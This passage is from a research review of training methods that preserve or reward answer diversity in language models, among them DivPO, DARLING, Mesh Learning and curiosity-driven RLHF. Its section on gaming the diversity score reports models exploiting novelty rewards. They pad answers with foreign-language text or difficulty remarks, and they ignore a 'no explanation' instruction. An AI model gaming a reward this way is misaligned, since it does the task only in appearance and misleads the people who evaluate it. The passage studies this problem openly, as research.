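Dierking and colleagues prove that the optimum changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, answers keep the relative probabilities that standard RLHF would give them. The new shares are proportional to

p_RLHF^(1−w) · q^w, where w = κ / (κ + β)

At β = 0.01, standard RLHF makes the bakery policy give the list almost every time. With a target of 40/30/30 and κ = 0.01, the policy still gives the list 99% of the time. With κ = 0.1, the mix is 64/19/17. A perspective in the target therefore keeps some probability even as β approaches zero, but that probability can be tiny if κ is small compared with the gap in rewards.

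The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide whether a prompt involves a chosen dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism, and another to rate where each answer falls between the two sides. It combines the ratings from all relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would require too many samples. The trained model could therefore meet the target by always answering the bakery question with the list and always answering other questions with direct recommendations. Dierking and colleagues consider an overall mix the more natural goal, but it would not help someone who asks the bakery question again hoping for a different answer.

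A preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for another. In both settings tested, the model's default answers moved towards the rewarded side of the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. The test did not cover whether the model remained steerable.

### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues dispute that models always need more variety. They divide the chance that two answers from a model match by the chance that two answers from people match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and below 1 means it is too varied. If people split 60/30/10 on the bakery question, two of their answers would match 46% of the time. If a model split 97/2/1, two of its answers would match 94% of the time, for a ratio of about 2.

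They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and Qwen3.5-2B was closest to the human level. On programming problems, the two Gemma models were too narrow and the two Qwen models too varied. The comparison included only accepted programs from people but any model program that Python could parse, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong solutions.

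SFT on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fewer examples could make the match worse, as when Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in fine-tuning.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of KL(human ‖ model). A model that closely imitates the population must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without closely imitating the population. A model that gave the reframing 60% of the time and the list 10% would have the same matching probability as the people in the example, but a very different mix of answers.

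### What developers must decide in advance

| Method | What developers must supply | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|
| CaPPO | A target entropy per token | 14 billion parameters |
| Conditional preference matching | A probability threshold for plausible text | 7 billion |
| Soft preference learning | Separate strengths for entropy and the reference policy | 7 billion |
| MARA | A score above which answers count as good | 3 billion |
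| Inverse probability scaling | A rule for when two answers count as the same | 4 billion |
| Stance-distribution matching | A list of perspectives and a target mix | 8 billion |
| SFT on human answers | A sample of answers from the right population | 4 billion |

All of these models are small by current standards, and most of the trials used only one or two of them. Larger models may respond differently, especially if their reference policies are already more lopsided.

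Methods that take their target from the reward model also inherit its preferences. If the reward model scores a direct recommendation below MARA's threshold, MARA does not make it more common. Stance-distribution matching could restore it, because the target mix does not depend on the reward. Developers would then have to decide how often a model should tell people to open a bakery, which they cannot determine from raters' comparisons alone.

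## Trials that reward or sample for variety

Developers can also keep the usual penalty and reward model but change which answers the language model learns from or how much credit each answer gets.

### Choosing rare answers for preference pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which uses both reward and rarity to build preference pairs from a model's own answers. The method samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It picks the rarest answer near the top of the pool's score range as the chosen answer and the most common one near the bottom as the rejected answer, then trains the model with the ordinary DPO loss. Developers who build pairs from a model's own answers often use the highest- and lowest-scoring ones instead.

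Suppose a pool of bakery answers scores between 0.20 and 0.80, and DivPO selects from the top and bottom 20% of that range. Any answer that scores at least 0.68 can be chosen, so a single reframing at 0.72 becomes the chosen answer even if a dozen lists score 0.80. The rejected answer might be a muddled list at 0.25. Like MARA, DivPO aims to make all good answers about equally likely.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, it used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people per model and divided the number of different names, places and jobs by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24% before training and, after training on fresh samples, 9% with DPO and 54% with DivPO. The advertised gain of 45.6% over DPO is in percentage points, and DivPO's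 score was more than six times as high. That version of DivPO measured rarity by how often names, places and jobs recurred, which is close to what the test measured. A version that used the model's own probabilities still reached 46%.

The gains were smaller for stories. When asked to list five keywords for a story title, the model trained with DivPO produced 75% more distinct words than the one trained with DPO, with a 6% lower reward score. The original Llama model then wrote one-paragraph stories from each set of keywords. Stories from the DivPO model's keywords had only 15% more distinct words than stories from the DPO model's, and 6% more than stories from the original model's own keywords. The method also discards most of the answers it generates. For the keyword task, the researchers generated 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles and trained on one pair per title.

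### Giving unusual answers more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep every preference pair but multiply each pair's loss by the winning answer's deviation, which is its average embedding distance from the other answers to the same prompt. They rescale the deviations so that the smallest is zero and the total equals the number of answers.

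This can be drastic when a prompt has few answers. Suppose a prompt has three bakery lists, 0.05 apart, and a reframing at a distance of 0.50 from each. The deviation, or average distance to the other answers, is 0.20 for each list and 0.50 for the reframing. After rescaling, the reframing has a weight of 4 and each list has a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from pairs in which a list is the preferred answer. With only two answers, the deviations are equal, so the method can't use datasets with a single pair per prompt.

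The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 421,000 stories that Reddit users had written in response to shared prompts, with upvotes as the measure of preference. The best Llama model wrote stories nearly as varied as the human ones, and a reward model trained on upvotes scored its stories about as highly as GPT-4o's. Models trained on the same stories without the weighting were also more varied than GPT-4o, so the human stories probably account for much of the difference in variety. PPO did not work in pilot runs on this dataset, so the results cover DPO and a related method, ORPO, but not policy-gradient training.

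In a direct comparison, weighted DPO produced more varied stories than DivPO at similar quality, but its quality dropped when there were four or fewer stories per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced the variety somewhat.

### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applies a similar idea to GRPO, in a method called DARLING. A classifier labels each pair of answers in a group as the same or different in meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

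For example, a group of four bakery answers might contain three lists of quality 0.9 and one reframing of quality 0.6. Each list differs from only one of the other three answers, the reframing, which differs from all three lists.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | DARLING reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each list | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
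| Reframing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.225 | +0.225 |

In this case, DARLING exactly reverses the direction of the update. If a rude reply of quality 0.2 replaced the reframing, it would earn only 0.20, less than a list earns, so an answer has to be reasonably good as well as different to score well.

Multiplication works only if the scores are positive. If the lists scored −0.9 and the reframing −0.6, their rewards would be −0.30 and −0.60, and the better, rarer answer would get the lower reward. Adding ten to every score would make them positive, but quality would then hardly matter next to diversity. A version that puts quality and diversity on a common scale and adds them avoids these problems, and it did almost as well in the experiments.

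Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They measured variety by counting the different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
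| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | GRPO without normalisation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

GRPO's fall from 5.28 to 2.08 is unusually direct evidence that policy-gradient training with a reward model can remove whole kinds of answer, not just different wordings of the same answer. The result doesn't show that the policy gradient is worse than other methods, because there was no ordinary DPO run for comparison.

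The row without normalisation is the fairest baseline because DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. That division magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless differences in score. Removing it accounts for more than half of DARLING's gain in win rate on the smaller model. The removal did little for variety by itself, but with normalisation left in, the diversity reward raised the number of different answers only to 3.35.

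DARLING also improved performance in mathematics. On four sets of competition problems, its average pass@1 was higher than GRPO's by 3.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 1.9 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. Its pass@128 was higher by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. The main extra work comes from the classifier, which needs labelled pairs for each kind of task and must judge up to 28 pairs in every group of eight answers.

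The chat results may overstate how well the method works, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as the classifier that scores NoveltyBench. *Creative Priming* (2026) later found that DARLING had the highest quality of any method tested, at 93.6 against 90.5 for the reference model, but slightly lower diversity, at 11.7 against 12.3. A rival method, DGRPO, more than doubled the diversity score but lowered quality to 87.5.

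### A bonus for unfamiliar text

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus for individual tokens, so it doesn't need to compare finished answers. A small separate network predicts the language model's internal state after each token, and the bonus is proportional to the prediction error. Unfamiliar text therefore gets a larger bonus, which shrinks as the network learns. A token gets no bonus if it was already the language model's most likely choice.

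The experiments used two Gemma and two Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries and general instructions, with ordinary PPO as the baseline. In all eight comparisons, a model's ten answers to the same prompt had more similar embeddings after PPO than after SFT. Four of those comparisons used general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues had found no meaningful difference.

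The bonus recovered 6% to 18% of that loss on summaries and 17% to 48% on instructions. Reward-model scores fell by at most 0.03 and often rose. The average improvements that Sun and colleagues report look larger because they include measures of wording. For the smaller Gemma model's summaries, the average improvement was 16.7%, but embedding similarity improved by only 4.3%.

Raising the KL penalty from β = 0.05 to 0.075 also increased variety and lowered reward, with or without the bonus. This fits the theory, unlike the summarisation runs by Kirk and colleagues.

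### Scoring several answers together

In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hamid, Orney and colleagues give one score to a whole set of attempts, based on their reward and diversity. As an invented example, suppose a set's score is its average quality multiplied by the number of different strategies and divided by the number of answers. Four bakery lists of quality 0.9 would score 0.225, while three of those lists and a reframing of quality 0.6 would score about 0.41. All four answers in the mixed set, including the lists, would share the credit, whereas DARLING would make those lists less likely.

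The researchers adapted PPO to this objective and tested it on algorithmic creativity tasks and simple grid worlds, where an agent follows instructions or navigates to a goal. The trained policies succeeded in more environments and had much higher pass@k coverage. The method restarts attempts from intermediate points to try other continuations, which adds computation. Restarting is easy with text because software can reuse the first half of an answer. The harder requirement is a good diversity function, which the researchers say was easy to design for their tasks but can be difficult to design elsewhere.

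*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons (2024)* applied a similar idea to preference data by comparing groups of responses instead of single ones. It reports that this method outperformed ordinary DPO in fiction writing with Llama 3 8B.

Pass@k training, which Zhipeng Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores a set by whether at least one attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is

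k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 8, the slope is 6.9 for a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, but only 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Ordinary training has a slope of 1 for both. Pass@k training therefore concentrates on hard problems, which should reduce the overtraining that Yuan and colleagues describe. But like pass@k itself, it gives no extra credit for a second correct method.

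When a reward model replaces the checker, the natural equivalent is to reward the best of k answers, which could make a model less cautious. Suppose a list always scores 0.5, while a reframing scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, but the better of two reframings averages 0.75. The objective would therefore favour the reframing, although a user who sees only one answer gains nothing on average.

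### Mesh Learning

Huang and colleagues propose a two-part remedy, Mesh Learning, alongside their strategy-collapse theorem. In the first part, coach prompting, a stronger model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) suggests four solution methods for each training problem, without calculations or answers. The model being trained makes separate attempts with each suggestion. For reasoning models, the prompt includes a warning that the suggested method may be misleading and an instruction to check whether it applies. The suggestions only have to be generated once, because the trained model proposes its own method when it is tested.

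The second part is a regulariser that compares how much each strategy has grown. For strategy i, let g_i be the average log probability of its correct attempts under the current policy, minus the average under the original model. With m strategies, the penalty is

μ · KL(uniform ‖ p), where p_i = e^(g_i) / Σ e^(g_j)

The regulariser's slope with respect to g_i is μ(p_i − 1/m), so it holds back strategies that have grown faster than the rest and helps those that have fallen behind. If two strategies have grown by 2 and 0, p is 0.88 and 0.12, and the regulariser pushes the first down and the second up, each with a strength of 0.38μ. If both have grown by 2, it pushes neither. It therefore pushes towards the starting balance, and a strategy that was rare before training can remain rare.

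The best-known results are two gains over the strongest competing method tested in each setting. On AIME26, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 13.4 percentage points higher, at 56.7% compared with 43.3%. That test has only 30 problems, each attempted four times, so the gain amounts to 16 more correct attempts out of 120. On GPQA, Phi-4-mini-reasoning's accuracy was 11.5 points higher, at 34.5% compared with 23.0%. The lower score is below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's four options, so some of the gain may come from finishing answers in the right format, not from better reasoning. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as 1.6 to 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

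The coach's suggestions alone explain little of this. Huang and colleagues added them to five standard training methods and tried each method with two models on four tests. Accuracy rose in 9 of the 40 comparisons, stayed the same in 8 and fell in 23. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME26 both with and without the suggestions.

GRPO's scores with and without the suggestions match to the decimal place in five of eight cases, including both tests on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the table may contain an error. The results suggest that the regulariser matters, but no run used it alone, so they can't show whether it would work without a stronger model to supply the strategies.

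In an example with two methods for finding a term in a sequence, the trained model used one method in three of ten attempts and the other in seven. Attempts that used the same method were more than 95% similar, so the model kept both methods but worded each in nearly the same way every time. For advice, the coach could suggest recommending, reframing and listing considerations as the different methods. The regulariser would then require some way to determine which attempts count as correct.

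### Gaming the diversity score

Rewarding any measure of variety creates an incentive to exploit the measure's flaws. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing DARLING's classifier with the share of four-word sequences in an answer that appear in no other answer. On math problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to add text in other languages or remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% under GRPO.

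In chat, the same reward produced answers that varied in wording but much less in meaning. They scored 95.6% for distinct four-word sequences, close to DARLING's 96.0%, but the number of different answers was 3.59, compared with DARLING's 5.49. Karouzos and colleagues later found a similar gap between wording and meaning in Olmo 3, which had no reward for variety.

A classifier that judges meaning is harder to fool, but it can still count minor differences as variety. When asked to name one website for buying a wallet and give no explanation, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a detailed justification despite the instruction. The researchers consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. The model did suggest more shops,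 but a user who wanted only a name would learn nothing from the second Bellroy answer.

The curiosity bonus carries a different risk. It can reward misspelt or surprising words, because these are also hard to predict. One of the summaries that Sun and colleagues print as examples of greater variety contains the non-word "grearndschools". Another changes the writer's interest in speech pathology to "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology". Two examples can't show how common such errors were.

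Human judgements provide only partial reassurance. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues had five of the paper's authors compare sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. The judges found the weighted model's stories more varied than GPT-4o's every time. They found them more varied than ordinary DPO's in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%. But agreement between the judges in the DPO comparison was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the effect of the weighting itself was hard to see.

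The annotators who judged curiosity-driven RLHF also preferred it to PPO for variety, based on 25 prompts from each dataset. But they had been asked to look for varied structure and paraphrasing. A model that rephrased the same bakery list five ways could score well on those criteria, so the variety they preferred may have been superficial.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines two deeper features of stories, their emotional arc and the type of opening they use. Both still collapsed when researchers trained the model with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. If so, a model could learn to vary names and settings while still telling stories with the same emotional arc.

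### Use in released models

Companies did much of this work. DivPO and DARLING came largely from Meta, curiosity-driven RLHF from Baidu, and deviation weighting from researchers at Midjourney and New York University. But none of the papers mentions a released assistant trained with these methods. The language models in the preference-training and RLHF trials had at most 8 billion parameters, except for a 70-billion-parameter model in DARLING's tests. The trials focused on quality and variety, so they don't show whether rewarding rare answers would make advice bolder or only produce a wider range of cautious advice.
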